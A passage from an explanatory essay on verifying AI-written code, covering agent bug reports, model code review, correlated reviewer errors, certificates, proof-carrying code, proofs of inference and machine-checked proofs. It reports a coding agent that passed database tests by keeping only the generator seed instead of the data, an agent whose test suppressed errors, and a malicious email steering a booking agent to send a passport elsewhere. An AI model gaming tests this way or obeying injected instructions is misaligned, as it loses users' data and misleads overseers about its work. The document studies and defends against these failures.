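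The researchers ran the agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, on more than 100 popular Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports, and they checked 50 by hand. Of these, 56 percent described a real bug, and 32 percent described one worth reporting to the package's maintainers. With only 50 reports checked, the share of real bugs could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 70 percent. If the 50 were typical, even the low end would mean some 400 real bugs in widely used software. A model then scored all the reports on a 15-point scale. Among the top-scoring ones, 86 percent described a real bug, and 81 percent described one worth reporting.

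One of the bugs was in NumPy, a standard package for numerical work. A function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. The agent found the bug by testing whether the numbers were positive, but the fix it suggested was wrong, and the researchers had to trace the error to an unstable calculation themselves.

The agent also made mistakes in its tests. In one run, a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed any error. The agent noticed this when it reread the test, and after it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug. In another case, the agent reported that a function for finding the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The agent had tested for a rule that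 looks obvious to an outsider, and only the maintainers could tell that it was wrong for this function.

### The database that stopped storing data

A program can also pass seemingly good tests that omit a requirement too obvious to mention. Krentsel and colleagues at UC Berkeley describe an agent asked to speed up a *key-value store*, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data.

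The tests filled the database with values from a generator, a routine that produces random-looking data from a starting number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same values. Instead of storing the values, the agent's program kept the seed and recalculated each value when a test read it. The results were always correct, and skipping the storage saved a lot of time.

More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Three million passes would have indicated a failure rate below one in a million for values from that generator, but the code would still have lost a customer's addresses and invoices almost every time.

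Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. They admit they hadn't thought to include in the written requirements that the database must keep whatever values its users supply. The tests also assumed predictable values, which real users don't provide. In the terms of the conditional guarantee, the specification wasn't faithful and the environment didn't behave as modelled. Fixing one gap would have left the other in place. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, adds that agents often lack the background knowledge that experienced employees take for granted. A human database engineer would hardly need to be told that the database must keep the values users supply.

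*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), the original account of the research, shows that the speed-ups can be real. Its system includes an adversarial auditor that looks for further tests the program might fail. The resulting databases passed both these tests and the ordinary ones, and they beat the best existing product in all 18 configurations, by up to 4.6 times. A coding agent without this system either cheated or produced slower databases. However, an auditor can still miss kinds of cheating that its tests don't cover.

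### A second model as reviewer

A second model can read the code and look for faults that no test covers. It would probably notice that a database never saves its data, or that a sorting function drops duplicates. Anthropic's permission classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did, so there is reason to expect that models can review code well too.

The best measurements come from the October 2026 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which uses 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed. Human reviewers had spotted half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the rest were fixed afterwards. Each reviewing agent got a copy of the project as it stood at the time, with later history removed and no hint that anything was wrong. The agent ranked its findings by severity, and three other models judged whether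 any of the top five described the known bug. The judges agreed almost perfectly with the researchers on a sample of 40 reviews.

The top reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Overall, Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of the bugs, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier, and newer models have come out since.

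These figures don't measure how many of the other findings were false alarms, and Opus 5 listed about six per review. They also cover only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and bugs nobody has noticed yet may be harder for models to find too.

When a bug was visible in the changed lines, the odds of catching it were 2.6 times as high as when the reviewer needed to know about other files or run the program. The odds were lower for large changes. They were also lower for bug fixes, perhaps because the agent concentrated on whether the fix worked. On another 800 tasks from two private code collections at a large company, detection fell by as much as 25.5 percent. Fewer than a quarter of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects.

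The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 percent of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent, so they rarely failed by looking in the wrong place. They mostly read and searched, and only 8 percent of their steps ran any code. This makes them easy to mislead. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved the change.

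### Faults that two reviewers both miss

If one reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, it seems that a second one with the same record should reduce the misses to 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. This is true only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the general case. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

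*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same error 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent, of the time. The 0.01 is the overlap expected by chance, and the 0.5 × 0.09 comes from shared weaknesses.

| Correlation between misses | Share of faults both miss | Out of 1,000 faults |
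|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches a little under half of what the first one missed. The second review may still be worth doing, but it catches much less than the nine tenths it would catch if the misses were independent.

Long before language models, engineers of some critical systems had several teams write the same program separately and chose each output by a vote among the versions, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they would in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random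 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more inputs.

Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs, within the 1.5 percent bound that 200 passes give. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Although the students had not copied from each other, they made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

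Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing more accurate models may not make them better at catching each other's mistakes.

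Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights and found a correlation of 0.25 between the models' written verdicts on false claims. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share depended at least as much on how often each model erred as on how different the two models were. The claims were short factual statements, so the correlation for code review could be higher or lower.

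Yang and colleagues' results suggest that variety doesn't help much there either. A single review by one OpenAI model found 57 percent of the bugs. Combining three reviews from that model found about 61 percent, and combining reviews from three different models found about 60 percent, both at more than three times the cost. Asking the single model for a more comprehensive review found about 63 percent at almost no extra cost.

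Models that vote on an answer can also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about as much as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

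Questions about law show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one. Agreement among models is much weaker evidence than the number of voters suggests, though users can still use disagreement to find questions that need a closer look.

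The surest way to make a second check different is to give it different evidence. Krentsel and colleagues argue that reviewers who work from the same requirements and tests will tend to miss whatever those leave out, however many reviewers there are. The database's requirements didn't mention keeping users' data, although a reviewer might have supplied that from common sense. Running the program on real data adds information that rereading can't. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 5 found a bug in the video downloader yt-dlp that other models missed, by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the new code. The pages had the form the code expected in only two of the nine cases tested.

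### When this evidence is enough to act on

A failed test or a confirmed finding from a reviewer proves that a program has a fault, and machines can now produce both for a few dollars. If the tests and reviewers find nothing, that is only a reason to think the program has fewer serious faults. Whether that is enough to justify using it depends mostly on what a missed fault would do.

The shop owner could run her discount program on 3,000 orders picked at random from last year and compare each result with a spreadsheet formula. If they all match and this year's orders are similar, fewer than about ten of her next 10,000 orders should go wrong, and she can refund those customers. The same record would be a poor reason to let a program delete customer accounts or send large payments abroad, because a single error may be impossible to reverse. Similarly, Yang and colleagues would let agents write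 and review a software team's code without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

Users can sometimes make errors easier to undo. Krentsel and colleagues recommend testing the new program on recorded data, then running it alongside the old one without letting it affect anyone. They would then release it to a small group of users before everyone else, with a tested way to revert at each stage. For the database, they would also add a monitor that compares every value it returns with the one the user saved. The monitor would have detected the error in the agent's version within the first few real records, while the old database still held a copy of everything.

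## Certificates supplied with the output

A *certificate* is extra data that the generator must supply to make its answer easy to confirm. The user doesn't have to gather the evidence herself, as she does with tests and second reviewers. She only runs a small checker, and she rejects the answer if the certificate is missing or fails the check.

A user can check the factors of 8,051 without any extra data, but an answer of "no, it can't be done" normally gives the user nothing to check. For some problems, a "no" can also come with a certificate that lets the user check it.

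### Splitting a network into two groups

Suppose the shop has five employees, and some pairs refuse to work together. The owner wants a morning shift and an afternoon shift, with no feuding pair on the same one. If each employee is a node in a network and each feud is a link, she needs to know whether the nodes can be split into two groups with no link inside either group. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this problem as its first example.

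At first there are four feuds: Ana–Ben, Ben–Carl, Carl–Dora and Dora–Eli. The program returns "yes" and a split that puts Ana, Carl and Eli on mornings and Ben and Dora on afternoons. The checker confirms that each employee appears exactly once and that every feud is between a morning person and an afternoon person. Those two conditions are all the owner asked for, so any split that passes is correct.

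Then Eli falls out with Ana. The program now answers no and returns a cycle of five links, Ana–Ben–Carl–Dora–Eli–Ana. The checker confirms that each link is on the owner's list of feuds, that the cycle ends where it began, and that the number of links is odd.

This proves the answer because Ana can't work either shift. If she works mornings, Ben must work afternoons, Carl mornings, Dora afternoons and Eli mornings, but then the fifth link requires Ana to work afternoons, which is a contradiction. Starting her on afternoons leads to the same problem. Every odd cycle produces this contradiction, however many other employees and feuds there are.

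A network therefore cannot have both a valid split and an odd cycle, so a program that gives the wrong answer has no certificate that would pass. A wrong answer could pass only if the program changed the problem, for example by adding a feud that doesn't exist, so the checker must use the owner's list.

The program can find either certificate with one method. It puts someone on mornings, puts everyone they feud with on afternoons, and continues outward, recording whose feud decided each placement. If two people on the same shift turn out to be feuding, the program follows its records from both of them back to the starting person. The two trails are either both even or both odd in length, so together with the last feud they form an odd cycle.

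The owner doesn't need to know any of this, not even that every network without a valid split contains an odd cycle. That fact matters to the programmer, because if it weren't true, a program might correctly answer no but have no odd cycle to give as proof. Finding the answer is also fast here, so the certificate saves the owner little computing time, but it means she doesn't have to trust the program.

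### Certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues call a method *certifying* if it returns each output with a witness that proves that output correct. They know of more than 100 such methods, including ones for finding shortest routes and maximum flows through a network.

One of the oldest finds the largest number that divides two others. For 8,051 and 3,569 the answer is 83. A user can easily confirm that 83 divides both, but a larger number might too. The method therefore also returns the multipliers 4 and −9:

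4 × 8,051 − 9 × 3,569 = 32,204 − 32,121 = 83

Any number that divides both 8,051 and 3,569 must also divide the left side, and therefore 83, so no common divisor can be larger than 83.

Certificates also make testing easier. A certifying program can be tested on any input, because the checker checks the result, so testers aren't limited to inputs whose right answers are already known. Two developers of LEDA, a library of certifying algorithms, adopted certification as a design principle after finding a bug in its routine for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines.

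The checker can have bugs, but it is usually much simpler than the program it checks. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes machine-checked proofs that several of LEDA's checkers are correct. McConnell and colleagues say that, besides having a simple checker, the user must be able to understand why the witness proves the answer.

### Proof-carrying code

A program from an untrusted source can come with a certificate too. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes how a computer can accept such a program after checking a proof that it is safe:

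1. The user publishes a *safety policy*. It states which operations are allowed and under what conditions, what will be true when the program starts, and what must be true when it finishes.
2. The producer compiles the program and derives a *verification condition* from it, a logical formula that can be proved only if the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the code.
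4. The user's machine derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the proof establishes that formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the machine can run the program as often as the user likes, with no further safety checks.

The fourth step stops the producer from proving something true but irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

Suppose the policy lets a program read only memory cells 0 to 99 and promises it a starting number *n* between 0 and 49. The program doubles *n* and reads that cell. The machine works backwards from the read. The cell number must lie between 0 and 99, and it equals 2*n*, so the formula is

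for every *n* from 0 to 49, 0 ≤ 2*n* ≤ 99

The proof is short because 2*n* is never more than 98. Necula writes that tampering is "either detected or harmless" with respect to the policy. If an attacker changes the program to read cell 2*n* + 2, the machine derives a different formula, which has no valid proof because it is false when *n* is 49. If the attacker changes it to 2*n* + 1 and supplies a matching proof, the machine accepts the program, which still reads only permitted cells.

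Loops are harder because the machine can't work backwards through an unlimited number of rounds. The producer has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every round, and prove that it does. Necula thought the main obstacle was finding invariants, and he doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs. He thought it more promising to have compilers write the proofs as they translate the code.

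The method worked well on small programs. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried it on packet filters, short programs that pick out network messages inside the core of an operating system, where a bad memory access could crash the machine. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. According to Necula, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in the usual restricted language, which relied on run-time checks.

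The user still has to trust the policy, the program that derives the formula, the proof checker and the description of the processor. Necula estimates that a basic version of the checker's core would take only a couple of pages of code. If the user wants more than safety, the policy is the weaker point. Necula's main example is a program that adds up the numbers in a list. Its policy requires only that the program read valid memory and return a whole number, so a program that returned zero for every list would pass.

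### Checking each run of a translator

A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run, often rewriting it to make it faster. Proving that a compiler always does this correctly is a huge job. *Translation validation* avoids that job by checking the output of each run against its input. The approach was applied to an optimizing compiler in 2000, according to *ForTress* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to translate Fortran into Python.

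The two versions don't always have to behave identically. For example, a compiler may replace the test "*x* + 1 is greater than *x*" with "true". A computer's whole numbers have a largest value, and whether the replacement is correct depends on how the language treats adding 1 to it. If the result is undefined, the replacement is allowed, since no program may rely on that case. If the sum wraps round to the lowest number, the replacement is wrong, and the largest *x* is a counterexample. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a *refinement*, which means the new version must give the same result as the original wherever the original's result is well defined.

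Alive2 is the standard checking tool for LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. It relies on an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. Alive2 handles only fixed number sizes, follows loops for a limited number of rounds, and can run out of time. Liao and colleagues have a language model write either a proof that a change is valid or a counterexample, and Lean's kernel checks the result. In their test, the system proved all 74 valid changes and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. Alive2 confirmed 20 of the 30 valid changes that had fixed number sizes and no loops. The sample covered only a restricted class of loops, so larger programs may be much harder.

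In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) use agents to speed up existing code. The agent must supply a faster function and a proof that it returns the same result as the original on every input. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. An agent that sees the test data in advance gains nothing by memorizing the answers, because the proof must also cover all other inputs.

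In tests by Ye and colleagues, agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 out of 189 small functions, though the median speed-up was only about 12 percent. The agents also made 92 proved replacements in 17 applications and sped up 47 of the 51 tasks tested. But the researchers first had to translate these applications from languages such as C and Rust into Lean, and they checked the translations only by running both versions and comparing the results. Only 15 of the 92 replacements were faster than the functions in the original languages. The proofs also don't cover input and output, which a real database needs, and the new functions keep any bugs in the old ones.

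### Proof-carrying output

Users can also ask language models for certificates. *Proof-Carrying Code Completions* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford) proposes that a model completing a user's code should also send a proof that the code has a chosen safety property. The user's own computer would check the proof.

In May 2026, Avni and colleagues extended the idea from programs to answers. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can always decide. Given signed inputs *x* and an AI system's output *y*, the pair is *φ-compliant* if and only if

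φ(*x*, *y*) = 1

Suppose a tax is 20 percent of income above $10,000, and a signed statement shows an income of $50,000. The tax is then $8,000, so an answer of $7,000 doesn't comply. The AI system returns its answer with a proof that it follows the tax rule, and the user checks the proof with an independent validator.

Before acting, the user also records a cryptographic *commitment* to the question, rule, answer, proof, validator version and time on a ledger that people can only add to. The commitment fixes these details without revealing them. If an auditor later asks for the proof, the user discloses it and can't substitute a different one. Avni and colleagues regard this record, more than the proof, as their main contribution to security.

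Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computations, for whether a self-driving vehicle complied with rules about its behaviour over time, and for the transparency of recommendations. These show that such rules can be written in logic and checked by machine. They are weaker evidence that proofs are always worthwhile, because a validator could calculate a simple tax bill directly. A proof saves more work when applying the rule takes a lot of computing. Producing proofs also has to be practical, and Avni and colleagues suggest that regulators publish small language models trained to produce them. The guarantee still holds only if the signed inputs are genuine and the rule is right.

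*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a proof for each action an agent takes. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most 2,000 euros, in hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and to send a passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and controls the agent's tools. For each action, it works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

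After a booking of 900 euros, the agent can prove that another booking stays within the budget if it costs up to 1,100 euros, including fees, but not if it costs 1,200. If a malicious email leads the agent to try to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists, so the passport isn't sent, even though the Airlock doesn't detect the attack.

The family no longer has to trust the agent, but it must trust the Airlock's software and its descriptions of the tools. If the booking service can charge more than its description allows, the proof doesn't guarantee that the family stays within budget. The hotel ratings come from a model with a fixed prompt, and both sides agree to accept them. The proof therefore establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, but the family may still dislike the hotel.

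### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic *proofs of inference* certify where an answer came from. Someone who pays for a particular model can't tell from the text whether that model wrote it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model at busy times, storing the model's numbers less precisely or dropping part of a long conversation.

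The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With each reply, it supplies a proof that a model with those weights produced that text from that prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose checker needs neither the weights nor a second run of the model. The system's arithmetic wraps round at about 2.1 billion. Without precautions, a wrong result could pass if it differed from the right one by that amount, much as 5 × 23 passed for 8,051 on the machine with eight binary digits. Solberg therefore proves limits on every intermediate value so that none can wrap.

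These proofs have become much faster to produce but still take far longer than the answers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves about 174 tokens a minute for OpenAI's early model GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and can go faster by spreading the work over many machines. Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

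Solberg's system also requires the provider to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. For the 32-billion-weight model, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. Song objects that providers run models with fractional numbers, so such a proof is about a substitute for the real model. Song's system checks random samples of the real computation. But at its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

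A proof of inference shows that the named model produced the $48,210 refund figure from the manager's prompt. Even a perfect proof wouldn't show that his firm paid out that amount, because the proof would be just as valid if the model had added wrongly. It does help when a good track record may belong to a model no longer in service, because it shows whether the answer came from the model with that record. If the manager had a certificate for the sum itself, he wouldn't need to know which model produced it.

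### Questions without a usable certificate

A small change to a problem can remove its short certificate. Suppose the shop owner adds a night shift and asks whether three shifts are enough to separate all the feuding pairs. If they are, the program can again return the split. If they aren't, nobody knows a short certificate that works for every network. The program could list every arrangement it ruled out, but for a large network the list might be far too long to check.

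McConnell and colleagues prove that any ordinary program can be made to certify its outputs, in a limited sense, without becoming much slower. But the construction is artificial and needs a formal proof that the program is correct, which the user usually lacks. For many problems, researchers have not yet found a natural certificate.

Some claims without a known short certificate can still be checked through an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks unpredictable questions. Suppose a friend says they can tell apart two wines that taste the same to you. You pour one at random, out of sight, and ask which it is. Someone who is guessing has an even chance of being right each time, and less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

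*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models to prove their answers in this way. A sound checker will rarely accept a wrong answer, even to questions the model handles badly, whereas a model's average accuracy guarantees nothing about any particular question. *How to Avoid Debate* explores interactive proofs with a single AI model, because checking by debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful.

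Many everyday questions are too imprecise for any of these methods. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes proving that an output meets a stated specification from proving that it is correct about the world, such as that a diagnosis is right. Koomullil attempts only the first, and lists each certificate's assumptions so that a user can reject them.

A valid certificate can also prove something other than what the user needed. If the shop's five employees all make up, a program can put them all on mornings and leave the afternoon empty. The split passes because no feuding pair shares a shift. Koomullil found a more serious gap when testing a system that lets an agent change files only after Lean has checked that the action meets certain conditions. The system blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions planted in the test, compared with 28 percent for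 a list of forbidden patterns. The rest got through because the conditions didn't cover them.

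## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written programs

A certificate usually covers a single answer, or one property such as staying within permitted memory. Formal verification aims to prove that a whole program meets its specification on every input. Experts have done this by hand for decades, but the work was so slow that ordinary software companies rarely tried it. Language models can now write both the program and its proof, and in 2026 people used them to verify code that millions of users depend on.

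### Proving that a loop is right

Suppose a model has written this program, which should add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
```

When *n* is 4, *s* goes from 0 to 1, 3, 6 and finally 10. The specification has two parts. The *precondition* states what must be true before the program starts, which here is that *n* is a whole number and not negative. The *postcondition* states what must be true when it finishes:

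*s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

A test with *n* = 4 confirms this for one number. A proof has to cover every *n*, even though the loop runs a different number of times for each. As in proof-carrying code, this takes an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the first round and again after every round. A suitable one here is

*s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and *i* ≤ *n*

Three conditions then remain to be proved:

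- **Entry.** At the start *s* and *i* are both 0. Since 0 = 0 × 1/2 and *n* is not negative, the invariant is true.
- **Each step.** Suppose the invariant is true and *i* is less than *n*, so the loop runs another round. The new *s* is *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1), which equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2. That is the invariant with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. And because *i* was less than *n*, *i* + 1 is at most *n*.
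- **Exit.** The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. The invariant says *i* is at most *n*, so *i* equals *n*, and *s* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

The entry condition ensures that the invariant is true at the start, the step condition ensures that each round keeps it true, and the exit condition ensures that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. A full proof also has to show that the loop stops. This loop stops because *n* − *i* decreases by one each round and can't fall below zero.

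Suppose the model had put the last two lines in the wrong order, adding *i* to *s* before increasing *i*. For *n* = 4 the program would return 6. The step condition fails because one round from *s* = 0 and *i* = 0 gives *s* = 0 and *i* = 1, but the invariant requires *s* = 1.

A proof can also fail when the program is correct. If someone leaves "*i* ≤ *n*" out of the invariant, the exit condition only establishes that *i* ≥ *n*, which isn't enough to conclude that *s* is the right sum. The proof needs a stronger invariant, but the program doesn't need to change.

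The algebra above treats *s* as an ordinary whole number. A machine that stores *s* in 32 binary digits, one of them for the sign, can't go higher than 2,147,483,647, and the sum passes that at *n* = 65,536. On such a machine the program is correct only with a stricter precondition, *n* ≤ 65,535. Testing every *n* up to 1,000 would not reveal this, but in a tool that models the machine's numbers, the proof will fail until the precondition is added.

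### Solvers and proof assistants

Two families of tools check such proofs. Dafny and Verus belong to the family built on SMT solvers. Dafny is a programming language, while Verus works on programs in Rust, a language popular for fast and security-sensitive software. In both, the author writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants next to the code. The tool works out the conditions to prove and passes them to the solver. For the step condition, the solver searches for values that make the invariant true before a round and false after it. If it proves that none exist, the condition holds for every input.

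Simple conditions therefore need no written proof. But a solver can run out of time or fail to reach an answer, especially when a formula multiplies unknown quantities together, and then the author has to help. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) lists the usual kinds of help: loop invariants, intermediate facts for the solver to prove first, and a statement of what shrinks on each pass through the loop, such as *n* − *i*. Most developers lack the background in logic to write these, so the Dafny project built a tool that uses a language model to propose them.

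In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the program is a definition and the claim about it is a theorem. The author proves the theorem with commands called *tactics*, each of which either settles a goal or breaks it into simpler ones. The software turns the tactics into a complete chain of logical steps, and a component called the kernel checks every step. This takes much more writing, but it can prove claims far beyond what a solver can settle alone, such as that no attacker can read a message. It also leaves less to trust, since Dafny users have to trust the solver and the translation into formulas.

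The two approaches can also be combined. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Microsoft that verifies ordinary Rust code by translating it into Lean. Rust strictly limits which parts of a program may change a piece of memory, so the translation can leave out most of the memory details that make proofs about such code tedious.

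### Writing, checking and repairing

A language model rarely gets a proof right the first time, so the usual method is a loop of repeated attempts. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version. "Vericoding" is the paper's name for having a model write verified code from a formal specification, rather than "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language.

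1. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps where the program and its proof should go.
2. The model writes text for each gap.
3. A script inserts the text into the original file and searches it for known ways of cheating.
4. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the completed file.
5. If the file passes, the task is done. If not, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

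In the experiments, the model had five attempts on most tasks and could change both the program and the proof. It could not change the specification, because the script copied only the model's text for the gaps into the file.

The search for cheating matters because these tools let authors leave work unfinished. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Verus, an author can tell the tool to assume something false, which makes it possible to prove anything. Both features are useful while a person is still working on a proof, but a model that leaves one in the finished file hasn't proved its program correct.

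In the loop example, if the model writes the last two lines in the wrong order, Dafny reports that a round might not preserve the invariant, and the model swaps them. If its next version lacks "*i* ≤ *n*", Dafny reports that the postcondition might not hold. The model adds it and the file passes, so neither mistake reaches the user.

Kleppmann considers proof scripts one of the best uses for language models because the proof checker rejects a wrong proof and the model can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the model would need ten attempts on average, and with a limit of five it would find a proof 41 percent of the time. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because the error messages help the model but it can also get stuck repeating one mistake.

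Retrying until a proof passes doesn't weaken the result. It does with tests, because a program retried until it passes may fit only the tested inputs. A proof covers every input in the specification, so one that passes on the hundredth attempt is as strong as one that passes on the first.

When the loop runs out of attempts without finding a proof, the cause is unclear. The program may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the proof may be too hard for the model. A counterexample shows which it is, and good tools supply one when they can.

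### From exercises to real software

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how often this loop worked on 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. The best success rate on the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

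The three rates are not a clean comparison of the languages because the Lean collection included thousands of tasks with no counterpart in the other two. Most of the tasks called for a single function, and models still needed close guidance for anything longer. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the research company Galois found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps in a proof assistant, but needed an expert as "project manager" to finish a whole proof.

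Those figures are now out of date. By the middle of 2026, people were using agents to verify complete pieces of software. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs in which two parts could make conflicting use of the same data. According to a Lean (2026) presentation, the 39,000 lines of Lean took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Nobody did the same work without AI to check that estimate, so the time saved is uncertain. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey had to find the new proof strategies.

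Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a larger effort in SPARK, a language with an SMT-based checker. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including the protocol that protects web traffic, and the checker proved 49,280 conditions about it. A person supervised the agent but wrote no code, and the supervision cost about 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. In September, Ho and colleagues reported 237,000 lines of Lean proving that 16,700 lines of Rust never crash and compute the right results. The code extends SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Agents wrote the proofs by themselves, but experts had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards.

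None of these projects reran the 2025 tasks, so they don't update the earlier percentages. They show that models can finish proofs of this size, but because they are successes that researchers chose to publish, they don't show how often models would succeed on an arbitrary program.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a still larger project with the startup Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source software. Each library comes with small test programs, called entry points, that pass their input to the library.

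According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers placed in the code). A fuzzer instead looks for an input that causes a crash. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could try a noticeable share of them.

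Choosing "it must not crash" as the property to prove also got around the lack of formal specifications for these libraries. The property applies to any program, and the existing entry points already defined what the program was and where its input came from. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, reports that the conversion from fuzz test to specification was automatic. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions took around 600,000 lines.

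Trying to prove the libraries safe also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a security hole in libexpat, a library for reading the XML data format, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. The method uncovers such bugs because wherever a proof gets stuck, the model has to look for an input that could break the condition being proved, and sometimes one exists.

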